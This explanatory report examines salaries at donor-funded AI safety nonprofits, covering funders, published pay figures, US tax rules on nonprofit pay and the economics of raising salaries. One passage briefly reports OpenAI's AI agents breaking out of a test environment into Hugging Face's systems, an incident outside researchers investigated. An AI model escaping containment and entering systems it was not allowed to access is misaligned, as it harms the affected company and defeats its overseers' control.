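# High pay and public criticism in donor-funded AI safety work

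## What is the dispute about pay, and who is arguing?

Nonprofits that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, get most of their money from a small number of wealthy donors. The people who give, distribute and receive this money disagree about how much of it should go to salaries. Suppose one of these nonprofits is choosing between two candidates for a research job. The stronger candidate would accept $500,000 a year, while the other, who is less able but still competent, would accept $150,000.

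Those who would hire the expensive candidate fear losing competence, meaning the staff's ability to make progress on the problem. Saving $350,000 does little to make up for hiring a researcher who misses a flaw in a safety method that the other candidate would have found. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an extreme case in which an employer looks only at candidates who pledge to give away everything they earn above a modest amount. That employer would certainly get committed staff, but the best person for the job might be unwilling or unable to make the sacrifice. The post treats missing out on that person as too great a loss when the job is important.

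Those who would hire the cheaper candidate have more varied concerns. They worry that a newspaper might find out about the salary, and that the more expensive candidate might be motivated by money. They also argue that $350,000 would pay for two more researchers at $150,000 each, with $50,000 left over.

### What the money pays for, and where it comes from

The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes the technical work as research aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The funder also pays for AI governance and policy work, and for "capacity building", which mostly means training people and helping new groups start.

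Redwood Research, one such nonprofit laboratory, has a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in Redwood and another outside organisation, METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises, working alongside two METR researchers.

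Most of Coefficient's own money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as backers of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The best public tally of who gives what is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which itself makes grants. It puts Coefficient's giving in 2025 at $409 million. The other funders in the table gave less than $160 million combined that year, so Coefficient gave roughly 70% of the total. For 2026 the table lists about $1 billion from Coefficient, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $100 million or less from each of the others, which lowers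 Coefficient's share to a little over half. These figures are rough. Manifund warns that some grants appear in more than one row, and several entries are best guesses. The rows are also not fully independent, since Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, close to Tallinn's $34 million.

Employers are in much the same position. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists a single general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 in its donor list, *Funders*. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has a broader funding base. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for the previous year's commitments, which is still so few that losing one would probably hurt.

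A few donors carry so much of the cost partly because nobody sells this work to customers. If a safety technique prevents a disaster, everyone benefits whether they paid or not. Governments could fund the work from taxes, but Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that they won't move as fast as philanthropy can. He is also wary of leaving it to the AI companies. TNW quotes him as saying "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Berger runs the biggest philanthropic funder, so he has a reason to like this argument, though it is a fairly standard one about public goods.

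Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that it took shape about fifteen years ago and has no leader. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019, a small sum for a global problem. The early donors were mostly people EA had persuaded, and they have had years to build up staff and grantees. AI is only one of the movement's causes. Coefficient, whose founders and early staff were sympathetic to EA, has also paid for trials of a malaria vaccine and campaigns to build more housing.

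Grantmakers stand between the donors and the employers, and decide which projects a philanthropic funder supports. Manifund counts only 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for those teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over several years and depend on a tiny number of advisers to vet the opportunities. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides its lead investigator, so two people may in effect decide whether a grantee can budget for a $500,000 researcher.

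### Why pay is a sorer point here than at most charities

Many charities employ people who could earn more elsewhere, but the gap is unusually wide in AI safety because the work requires largely the same skills that frontier labs hire for. These labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million at a frontier lab, and over $30 million for a few stars. The upper figures come from a salary-tracking website and news reports, so they could be quite inaccurate. If a candidate could earn about $1 million at a lab, a $500,000 offer is a 50 per cent pay cut. Defenders of that salary can truthfully call it a sacrifice, while critics who compare it with normal charity pay call it a windfall.

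High pay at AI companies attracts more than the few people who get the largest offers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention a package of $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered to one researcher, and suggest that technical experts on more modest salaries might well reconsider their careers. Safety nonprofits often compete for staff with the companies whose systems they study.

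Competition for staff is more than an ordinary hiring problem because effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding, started from an ethic of frugal giving. Many effective altruists publicly pledge to donate at least 10 per cent of their income. AIM, a charity incubator that works mostly on poverty and animal welfare, explains its own low pay by saying that money it doesn't spend on itself can go to effective charities. It broadly accepts the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that taking much more than one needs is hard to justify when the money could help people who have much less. AIM's co-founder drew the lowest salary in the organisation for most of its history. In 2026 AIM raised its pay because it concluded that it had taken restraint too far, but it kept the principle that salaries should be based on need.

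Rosenfeld's forum post *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, from the spring of 2022, has become a reference point in this debate. Rosenfeld (2022) remembered meet-ups a few years earlier where members shared a discomfort about eating in fancy restaurants, because of what the money could do if they donated it. He also passed on a suggestion that the community keep in mind the lives its money might otherwise save, at about $5,000 each. At that rate, the gap between the two candidates comes to 70 lives a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a donor who has set money aside for AI safety would rarely have spent the difference on malaria nets. But calculations like this one drew many people into effective altruism, and they still make them when the subject is AI.

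### Three objections that people run together

Half of Rosenfeld's complaint was about "optics", meaning how spending looks to outsiders, donors and newcomers, whatever its real merits. (The other half was that easy money clouds the judgement of those who receive it.) He thought EA spending was probably very good overall, but reported that people often perceive it as wasteful and self-serving, and feared that this would bring outside criticism and put off promising newcomers. His main examples were flights, student retreats and restaurant dinners, so applying his point to salaries extends it, though that seems reasonable.

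Another objection is that high pay attracts the wrong people. In *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, Ozden (2022) offered the speculative hypothesis that generous salaries would draw in staff for whom altruism is a weaker motive, and that an organisation full of such staff would slowly drift from its purpose. Forum writers use "value alignment" for how far a worker shares the organisation's aims, but "commitment" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the alignment of AI systems. In Ozden's example, a less committed researcher might choose the most stimulating questions over the most important ones. This could happen even if nobody outside the organisation noticed. AIM, after years of paying little, now says that low pay also favours people with savings, family money or a higher-earning partner, whether or not they are more committed.

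High pay may also be poor value for money. Even a devoted candidate whose salary never becomes public might cost more than she is worth if three people at $150,000 each would achieve more together. That depends on how much better she is, and on whether several good researchers can do what one excellent researcher does. Epoch AI argues that at frontier labs they often can't, because limited computing power restricts the number of experiments, which makes choosing the right ones more important. Whether the same holds at a nonprofit depends on the project.

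Only the complaint about appearances is about optics, and each of the three complaints can easily arise without the others. If the $500,000 salary stayed secret, nobody would need to worry about headlines, but the candidate could still be mercenary or overpriced. If she had been giving away half her income for a decade, doubts about her motives would look silly, but a hostile reporter could still print the number. The remedies also differ. An organisation can explain its pay in public, interview more carefully for commitment, or redo its sums, but each of these leaves the other two problems largely unchanged.

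The objection about optics is connected to the question of value because a bad headline can lead a donor to withdraw, a recruit to stay away or a politician to stop returning calls. Someone who says only that a salary "looks bad" hasn't estimated those losses, but anyone who can estimate them should add them to the cost of the salary when judging its value.

### Who has what at stake

The large funders have plenty of money and want to turn it into results quickly. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that the organization often encourages grantees to consider larger budgets, including for "higher salaries to compete for top talent". She also wrote that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. For a funder in that position, leaving a job unfilled is a bigger risk than paying a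 high salary. But it also has a reputation to protect, and Berger concedes that the label "effective altruism" carries "a lot of baggage".

Employers see how pay affects individual hires. AIM says that at least three times in eighteen months it lost its preferred candidate over a gap of around £5,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the figures above. Employers also look at each other's pay. In *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*, Kidd compared nonprofit salaries while his own organisation, the research training programme MATS, was reviewing its pay. He found that AI safety and EA staff were "highly compensated", but that pay was inconsistent between similar organisations. A nonprofit that pays much more than similar organisations may be hiring their staff without adding anyone to the field.

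Staff gain directly from higher pay, so their arguments for it deserve some suspicion. But they also know from experience how low salaries affect them. In AIM's staff survey of April 2026, 47 per cent said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work. AIM pays far less than many AI safety groups, so that figure probably doesn't apply to those groups.

High pay could take away small donors' reason for giving, since someone who donates a tenth of an ordinary income may not want it to go to a person who earns several times as much. Their gifts make little difference to the budget, as $5,000 covers 1 per cent of the expensive candidate's salary and Epoch AI's list of funders starts at $70,000. Small donors may also lose influence. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven co-founders of Anthropic have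 pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and people that rich may find $500,000 for a researcher unremarkable. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, also notes that a Coefficient employee has urged organisations to expect more press attention if the money arrives.

Outside critics mostly want something other than lower salaries. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, said publicly that groups with ties to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher AI regulation, AFP reported in November 2026. Opponents of that regulation can use pay as evidence about motives. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* opened its attack on Irreplaceable, a group that recruits student protest organisers, with the $2,000 a week it was paying. That would come to $104,000 over a full year, less than the cheaper of the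 two candidates would cost.

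## What do AI safety nonprofits pay, and what limits them?

Both salaries in the example of the two candidates are realistic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, advertises research jobs at up to about $503,000 a year, and FAR.AI paid one of its research scientists about $136,000 in 2024. Job advertisements show the range an employer is prepared to pay now, while tax returns show what named people received, though the newest returns in public databases are for 2024. Outsiders rely mainly on press reports, often second-hand, to learn about the shares that private companies give their staff.

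### What the nonprofits pay

METR (2026) offers research staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and is open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional people. It seems to have raised this range by 12 to 14 per cent within a few months. A March 2026 copy of the advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, lists $250,000 to $450,000, while another copy, METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, was still online in June and lists the current figures. By late August, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offered $402,048 to $578,583 to people who would spend weeks at a time inside frontier labs investigating incidents. That job needs rarer skills, so it isn't evidence of a second general rise.

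Some roles at METR pay less. The job site 4 Day Week's profile *METR* lists $153,000 to $215,000 for an IT systems engineer, compared with $492,000 to $578,000 for the head of information security.

Nobody listed on METR's most recent tax return on the databases, for 2024, earned as much as the minimum METR now advertises for researchers. The news organisation ProPublica republishes the return as *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* (METR's full name), which lists eleven paid people. The best paid received $268,462, including money from related organisations. Some of the 2024 figures may cover only part of a year, which would make the rise in pay look bigger than it was.

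The widest collection of pay figures for the field is the one Kidd made for MATS, using data for 2019 to 2023 from ProPublica's database. He found that the most common pay in 2023 was about $178,000. The sample leans towards senior people because nonprofits don't have to name most staff who earn under $100,000, but he thought this made little difference to the medians. He left out OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and he warned that the best-paid people at Open Philanthropy probably worked for its separate company, whose pay isn't in the data.

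Kidd cited Redwood Research and FAR.AI as an example of inconsistent pay, and the newer tax returns still show a gap. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood paid its chief scientist $314,922 and its chief executive $272,164 in 2024. A third researcher received $141,452 for the seven months before he left, or about $242,000 a year. Siviq, another site that republishes tax data, lists $229,331 for FAR.AI's chief executive in the same year and about $135,000 each for a research scientist and a research engineer. Kidd guessed that differences in funding were the main cause, which may have been true in earlier years. But in 2024 FAR.AI took in $24.3 million, while Redwood took in $22,060 and relied on its reserves. Different pay policies seem a likelier explanation, at least for that year.

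Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has the highest salary in these returns. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists his pay as $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. Critics have since used the 2024 figure against him. MIRI's chief executive received $241,531 in 2024. In 2021, MIRI had also paid an employee who was neither an officer nor a director $599,902, more than four times what its president received. Very high salaries in AI safety therefore predate the present funding boom, though they were rare.

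Pay at two other Californian nonprofits falls in between. The Center for AI Safety paid its executive director about $321,000 in 2024 and a research engineer $192,000, according to LucidoData's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The two best-paid leaders of Constellation, whose Berkeley offices METR uses, received $274,975 and $249,664 before benefits, according to LucidoData's *CONSTELLATION RESEARCH CENTER INC*.

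Governments pay less. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models, advertised packages of up to £145,000 in 2025, or a little under $200,000. About half of that was a special allowance for technical staff, who can earn far more elsewhere than ordinary civil service pay scales allow. A senior researcher there would need a pay rise of nearly 50% to reach the bottom of METR's range, although London and Berkeley are different labour markets.

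### How far ahead the labs are

OpenAI doesn't publish its pay, but US employers must report to the government the wages they offer skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas. Dagens, a news site, collected a year of these filings up to December 2025, which show base pay at OpenAI of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists and $210,000 to $460,000 for research engineers. Dagens also repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's more than 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million in shares. Dagens doesn't state the period, but companies normally account for such awards by the year, so the comparison below treats the figure as annual.

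| Employer and job | Pay | Year | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, research staff | $285,548–$503,116 base | 2026 | Advertised | METR |
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 | 2026 | Advertised | METR |
| METR, best-paid person | $268,462 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | ProPublica |
| MIRI, head researcher | $599,970 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | ProPublica |
| MIRI, chief executive | $241,531 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | ProPublica |
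| Center for AI Safety, executive director | about $321,000 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | LucidoData |
| Redwood Research, chief scientist | $314,922 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | ProPublica |
| Constellation, best-paid leader | $274,975 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | LucidoData |
| FAR.AI, chief executive | $229,331 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | Siviq |
| FAR.AI, research scientist | $135,623 | 2024 | Filed (tax) | Siviq |
| AI safety and EA nonprofits, most common pay | about $178,000 | 2023 | Filed (tax), compiled | Kidd |
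| UK AI Security Institute, top package | £145,000 | 2025 | Advertised | Institute's job advertisements |
| OpenAI, research scientist | $245,000–$685,000 base | 2025 | Filed (visas) | Dagens |
| OpenAI, average shares per employee | $1.5 million | 2025 | Press report | Dagens |
| Meta, offer to one researcher | $250 million over four years | 2025 | Press report | Sanders and Schneier |

METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and on base pay alone the claim holds up. The midpoint of METR's research range is about $394,000, roughly 85 per cent of the $465,000 midpoint for research scientists at OpenAI. OpenAI's research engineers are arguably the fairer comparison, because METR's advertisement emphasises engineering and execution more than research science. The midpoint of their range is $335,000, about $59,000 below METR's.

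If the research scientist at OpenAI also receives the average $1.5 million in shares, her total compensation (salary, bonus, benefits and shares) is at least $1,965,000, about five times METR's $394,000. Shares account for more than 95 per cent of the gap of about $1.57 million, and base salary for only $71,000.

METR can't give its staff shares, because a nonprofit has no owners. It does match their retirement savings up to 8 per cent of salary, and *METR* lists yearly allowances of $15,000 for taxi rides, $7,500 for wellness and $5,250 for training. Together these might be worth about $50,000 to someone who used them all, on top of insurance and free meals, but that is still far less than $1.5 million.

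The lab's pay may be worth less than it appears. The $1.5 million average includes some enormous awards, so the typical employee probably gets less. Staff may have to wait years before they own the shares or can sell them, and the price could fall. But even if a candidate valued the shares at half the reported amount, the lab's offer would be worth about $1.2 million, three times METR's. Epoch AI's lower estimate of around $1 million in total for a researcher at a frontier lab also leaves a large gap, nearly 90 per cent of which is outside base salary.

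The package Meta reportedly offered works out at $62.5 million a year, enough to pay more than 150 METR researchers. Hardly anyone gets such an offer, and we can learn little from it about what a nonprofit needs to pay for an ordinary good hire.

### What nonprofits must disclose

US law does not cap nonprofit salaries, but it requires nonprofits to publish what their leaders and best-paid staff earn, allows the government to penalise unreasonably high pay, and taxes pay above $1 million.

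Nonprofits publish their pay figures on Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to ProPublica, an organisation with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can use a shorter form, and one with revenue below $50,000 need only send an electronic postcard. All the safety nonprofits named in the table filed the full form for 2024, even Redwood, which had little revenue that year.

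On the full form, the organisation names all its officers, directors and trustees, whatever it pays them. It also names "key employees", who have significant responsibility for running the organisation and earn over $150,000, and the five best-paid of the remaining staff who earn over $100,000. At a small nonprofit, that can include everyone with a good salary. FAR.AI reported 22 employees in 2024 and named all six who received more than $100,000. At an organisation where dozens of researchers earn over $285,000, most of them would not be named.

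A nonprofit must give its last three returns to anyone who asks. FAR.AI posts its returns on its website under the heading *We are committed to transparency*. But a return for 2026 isn't due until May 2027, and the organisation can easily get an extension to November. If someone started in January 2026 on $500,000, their pay might not become public until nearly two years later.

A US nonprofit that hires one very highly paid researcher should assume that her name and pay will become public, and that a reporter will be able to find them in a minute or two. The same researcher would have much more privacy at OpenAI. If she needed a visa, the company would file her job title and base pay, but not the shares that make up most of her income. The public record therefore makes nonprofit pay look higher relative to lab pay than it is.

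### When pay counts as excessive

A US charity may pay only "reasonable compensation", which Treasury regulations define as what similar enterprises, whether taxable or nonprofit, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. A safety organisation can therefore cite AI companies' salaries to justify its own. The top of OpenAI's base range for research scientists, $685,000, is above every nonprofit salary in the table.

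It is less clear how much of a lab's share awards a board could match in cash. Regulators look at total compensation, which helps the board's case. But an official might reasonably doubt that a donor-funded nonprofit with fifty staff is a "similar enterprise" to a company with thousands of employees and investors hoping for a large return.

The penalties in Section 4958 of the tax code apply only to people with substantial influence over the organisation, such as the chief executive, the finance chief, board members and their close relatives. They usually don't apply to a researcher who manages nothing important, even one with a very high salary.

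Suppose a nonprofit pays its chief executive $900,000 when comparable employers would pay $600,000 for the same work. The excess benefit is $300,000. She has to return that amount with interest and owes a tax of 25 per cent of it, or $75,000. If she doesn't return it in time, she owes a further tax of 200 per cent, or $600,000. Board members who knowingly approved the salary together owe 10 per cent of the excess up to a limit of $20,000, which is the amount they would owe here. In a serious case the IRS can also revoke the nonprofit's tax exemption, which would probably do far more damage than the taxes.

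Boards can protect themselves by having members with no personal interest in the decision approve the pay in advance, rely on data about comparable jobs, and write down their reasons at the time. The law then presumes that the pay is reasonable, and the IRS has to produce evidence against it. Section 4958 also doesn't apply to the fixed pay in a newcomer's first contract if they had no influence over the organisation before signing. This exception could help a nonprofit hire a director from a frontier lab.

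According to FAR.AI's return, which Siviq reproduces, its directors compared pay with that at organisations of similar size, field, location and "non-profit nature". This was cautious, since the rules would have let them include companies. If safety nonprofits mostly compare themselves with one another, their salaries can stay far below the market for years without any board feeling that it is underpaying, and a large rise at METR then gives all the others grounds to raise theirs.

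### The tax above $1 million

Under section 4960 of the tax code, which Congress added in 2017, a nonprofit owes a 21 per cent excise tax on whatever it pays an employee above $1 million in a year. The tax is based roughly on taxable wages and counts pay from related organisations, so splitting a salary between two linked nonprofits doesn't avoid it. An exception for doctors and other licensed medical staff isn't relevant to AI safety nonprofits.

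On a $2 million salary, the employer owes 21 per cent tax on the amount above $1 million. The tax comes to $210,000, or 10.5 per cent of the salary, and brings the employer's total to $2.21 million before benefits and payroll taxes. This would raise the cost of matching OpenAI's total compensation in cash, but a donor willing to spend $2 million on one researcher would probably be willing to spend $2.21 million.

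Until recently the tax covered only an organisation's five best-paid employees each year, along with anyone who had been in that group in an earlier year since 2017. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 extended it to all employees, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. The change doesn't affect a nonprofit with only one highly paid employee. But for a new institute that hires ten researchers at $2 million each, it doubles the first-year tax, from $1.05 million on five of them to $2.1 million on all ten.

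A private AI company doesn't pay the section 4960 tax and can generally deduct its researchers' salaries from its taxable profits. Publicly traded companies can't deduct pay above $1 million to their top executives. Because the corporate tax rate is also 21 per cent, losing that deduction costs a profitable company about as much as section 4960 costs a nonprofit. One purpose of the 2017 law was to treat the two alike, but nonprofits are now at a disadvantage in paying ordinary researchers.

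All the nonprofit salaries in the table are well below the $1 million tax threshold. The highest, at MIRI, could rise by two-thirds without exceeding it.

### What budgets allow

Budgets have limited pay more than the law has. Paying one researcher $2 million, plus the tax, would have taken more than a quarter of the $8.2 million METR spent in total in 2024. At FAR.AI, it would have cost nearly as much as the entire $2.26 million bill for salaries and benefits. Even hiring the $500,000 candidate would have added 22 per cent to that bill.

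Budgets have grown since then. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its $36 million grant from Coefficient would be enough to pay the $500,000 candidate for 72 years, or someone earning $2 million for about 16 years, including the tax. METR has fewer funding options than most. According to *METR*, it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its salaries therefore depend largely on whether philanthropists think its staff are worth the money.

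## When is a very high salary worth its cost?

A donor who pays $500,000 a year for the stronger candidate instead of $150,000 for the other gives up $350,000 a year that could have gone elsewhere. The higher salary is worth its cost if the donor values the difference in what the two would accomplish at more than $350,000 a year. Most people in the dispute would probably accept that test, but they disagree about how much better the best people are and how many more of them a nonprofit would get by raising its pay.

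### How much better one researcher can be

Some people who study productivity have argued that researchers vary a hundredfold in their output. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within effective altruism, reports that estimate in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* but itself claims only that workers in skilled jobs usually differ a great deal in output. It adds that an employer who makes a couple of hires a year can take them all from the very top of the pool, where the gap between one candidate and the next is typically wider.

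If AI safety research is like this, a salary that looks absurd could be worth paying. But the employer has to decide before the hundredfold differences show up in the work. Suppose the $500,000 candidate has a one in five chance of doing work worth $3 million a year, and will otherwise do work worth $500,000, the same as the cheaper candidate. On average, her work is worth $500,000 a year more, which justifies the extra $350,000 in salary. If her chance is only one in ten, her work is worth $250,000 more on average, and the cheaper candidate is the better choice.

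Employees also take up managers' time, which complicates the comparison. 80,000 Hours gives a made-up example in which three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would use up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. Subtracting that time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the runner-up but five times as much net value. This is a good reason to leave a job empty if the only candidates are mediocre, but not to pay the best candidate five times the salary, because the employer still gains just $40,000 by picking them over the runner-up. The manager's time affects that choice only if one of them needs less of it, as a researcher who works well alone probably would.

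### What employers thought their hires were worth

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people, mostly senior staff at EA organisations. It asked how much money would have exactly compensated them for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports that the medians rose to $3 million and $450,000 when much the same question was asked a year later.

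The 2018 respondents included staff of Open Philanthropy, MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, but few of the jobs they priced were in AI safety research. Typical senior jobs were chief executive, director of research and director of operations, and typical junior ones were research assistant, events organiser and web developer. In a separate question closer to AI safety, respondents estimated what Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million for adding the person permanently, not for three years.

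In 2018, a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and another tenth at $20 million or more. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to change their views much because of these numbers, and by 2019 it had given more reasons for caution. Most respondents had apparently spent a couple of minutes on the question. Some may have forgotten that losing a hire frees up a manager to do other things. A leader whose organisation raises money easily might name a huge sum because it has little use for more money, so a donor can't learn the staff's value from that answer. The question was also about staff the organisation had already hired and trained. The next hire is worth less because the employer still has to find, train and learn to trust them.

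Some estimates could also have been too low, since a leader who names a high figure is in effect telling donors that their gifts matter little. On balance, 80,000 Hours thought mistakes were probably inflating the estimates, but it still took them as evidence that leaders valued recent hires very highly, plausibly above six figures a year in donations. A commenter on the forum's copy of *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* wanted to drop the question because it had needed so much clarifying for so little benefit.

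The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* comes closer to what a donor needs to know. It asked organisations at a meeting of EA leaders how much more their preferred candidate was worth than the runner-up in a typical hiring round. The answers averaged $455,278 for a senior job and $88,737 for a junior one. The organisations valued filling the job, rather than leaving it empty, at $1,450,000 for a senior job and $272,222 for a junior one. By these estimates, an employer who hired the runner-up would keep about two-thirds of the value of the hire.

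A typical preferred candidate for a senior job would justify the extra $350,000, with about $105,000 to spare, if the $455,278 is for one year, but not if it covers several years. The 2024 figures are also averages, which a few very large answers can pull up. In 2018 the average for a senior hire was $7.4 million, more than twice the median.

### Why they didn't simply pay more

In the late 2010s, EA organisations in the US paid senior staff up to about $180,000 a year. It seems odd that employers who valued such people at around $1 million a year paid them so little while complaining that they couldn't find enough of them.

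In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked some of the leaders about raising salaries. One knew of no reasonable way to buy more qualified people, because "They just don't really exist." Another thought the real shortage was of time to train people and come to trust them. Some faced institutional limits on pay. Several worried that existing staff would resent a better-paid newcomer unless they got raises too. One expected high pay to look bad to donors and do little good, since the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. A few said they would raise salaries.

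One of the leaders suggested that raising salaries by 50 per cent might increase hiring by about 10 per cent, because it would change the mind of one candidate in ten. In a 2021 forum discussion, someone who had hired for an EA charity guessed that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of workers by only about 10 per cent.

If that guess is right, extra workers are very expensive. A field with 100 suitable workers on $100,000 each costs donors $10 million a year. Doubling the pay brings in ten more people and raises the cost to $22 million, so donors spend an extra $1.2 million for each person added. Of that, $200,000 is the new worker's salary, and the other $1 million pays for raises of $100,000 to ten people who were already willing to work for the old salary.

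The general result depends on the labour supply elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage rise in suitable workers for each one per cent rise in pay. Suppose *N* people each earn a salary of *w*, and the field wants one more. The workforce has to grow by a fraction 1/*N*, so pay has to rise by a fraction 1/(*eN*). Giving that raise to all *N* people costs *w*/*e*. The newcomer's salary costs a further *w*, so for small raises the total cost of one more worker is

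*w*(1 + 1/*e*).

After a large raise, the newcomer earns noticeably more than *w*, so the cost becomes *w*(1 + 1/*e* + *r*), where *r* is the raise as a fraction of the old salary. When *e* is 0.1, doubling a $100,000 salary gives a cost of $100,000 × (1 + 10 + 1), the $1.2 million above.

| Raise for everyone, from $100,000 | Extra workers | Elasticity | Cost of each extra worker | Origin of the guess |
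|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.1 | $1.2 million | Forum discussion, 2021 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2 | $650,000 | A leader surveyed by 80,000 Hours, 2017 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | $320,000 | Hypothetical case, 2021 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | $210,000 | Added for comparison |

This largely explains the puzzle. An employer can value its staff at ten times their salaries and still be right not to raise them. The 2018 median value for a senior hire works out at $1 million a year. If the leaders had already subtracted the salary, as in theory they should have, the work itself was worth about $1.1 million. Doubling everyone's pay to get one more such person for $1.2 million would still lose money. Similarly, a junior hire's work was worth about $250,000 a year, so a general raise would make sense only if the elasticity were close to 1.

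Even a rich donor should compare the extra hire with what else $1.2 million could buy, now or later. In 2017 the median leader thought that doubling an organisation's funding would let it do 28 per cent more good. By that standard, using the new money to double salaries would be a poor choice if it brought in only 10 per cent more people.

### How far to trust the pessimistic guess

The 10 per cent figure was a guess. The person who made it reported that salary was rarely the deciding factor when candidates chose between his organisation and others, probably in fewer than one case in five. But his report covers only people who applied, and the salary may have deterred others from applying.

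The guess assumes that committed people care little about money, in which case they should be happy to give a raise away. If staff donated half of the $1 million in raises to causes the donor rates as highly as its own, the real cost of the extra worker would fall from $1.2 million to about $700,000. A critic made this point in 2021, and noted that effective altruists in well-paid jobs rarely give away more than half their income, which suggests that money matters to them more than the guess assumes. The argument has a gap, because someone can choose jobs for the mission and still spend a raise on a bigger flat. Even so, $1.2 million looks like a high estimate.

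Higher pay might also lead existing staff to work better or stay longer. The leader who gave numbers in 2017 thought a 50 per cent raise would make them 5 to 10 per cent more productive. If doubled pay made 100 people 5 per cent more productive, that would be like adding five workers, and the $12 million would buy the equivalent of 15 workers at $800,000 each. In 2021 both sides expected these effects to be small, though they would add up across a whole workforce.

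The calculation also counts every worker as equally productive. If output is as uneven as some people believe, a raise that attracted only one extra person could easily be worth it if that person was exceptional. A raise might also attract ten people and improve nothing. Finding out whether higher pay attracts more capable people or just less committed ones requires evidence that this formula doesn't provide.

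The elasticity is also higher for one nonprofit than for the whole field, because some of its extra applicants will come from similar organisations. A funder as large as Coefficient should use the lower figure, which counts only people who are new to the field.

Stefan Schubert made the fullest case for higher pay in effective altruism on the forum in 2022. He argued that average pay should be substantial because the effect on recruitment and motivation would outweigh the expense, especially now that the movement had more money. A critic who ran a small organisation raised the same point as an objection, replying that higher salaries at one group might simply take good candidates from another. He added that an employer can spend only its budget, so it makes little difference to him if a job does £1 million of good a year. Schubert answered that budgets aren't fixed, and that funders should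 consider the value of the work when setting them. He admitted that he had no hard data and called for economists to collect some.

### Paying one person more than the rest

Most of the $1.2 million goes on raises for people already there. If the donors in the example paid the ten newcomers $200,000 and left everyone else on $100,000, each newcomer would cost a sixth as much.

The same applies to the candidate who wants $500,000. Suppose she would join a team of ten researchers who each earn $150,000. If nobody else gets a raise, hiring her costs $500,000 a year. If her colleagues each get a 10 per cent raise to prevent resentment, it costs $650,000. If they all get $500,000, it costs $4 million, eight times what an employer would estimate from her salary alone.

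Schubert favoured unequal pay because he thought jobs probably differ greatly in how much good they do, so funders should use money to encourage people to take the most important ones. The higher salary then depends on the job rather than the person, which is easier to defend to colleagues. METR already pays far more for cyberforensics than for IT systems engineering. Paying two researchers in the same team $500,000 and $150,000 would be much harder to explain.

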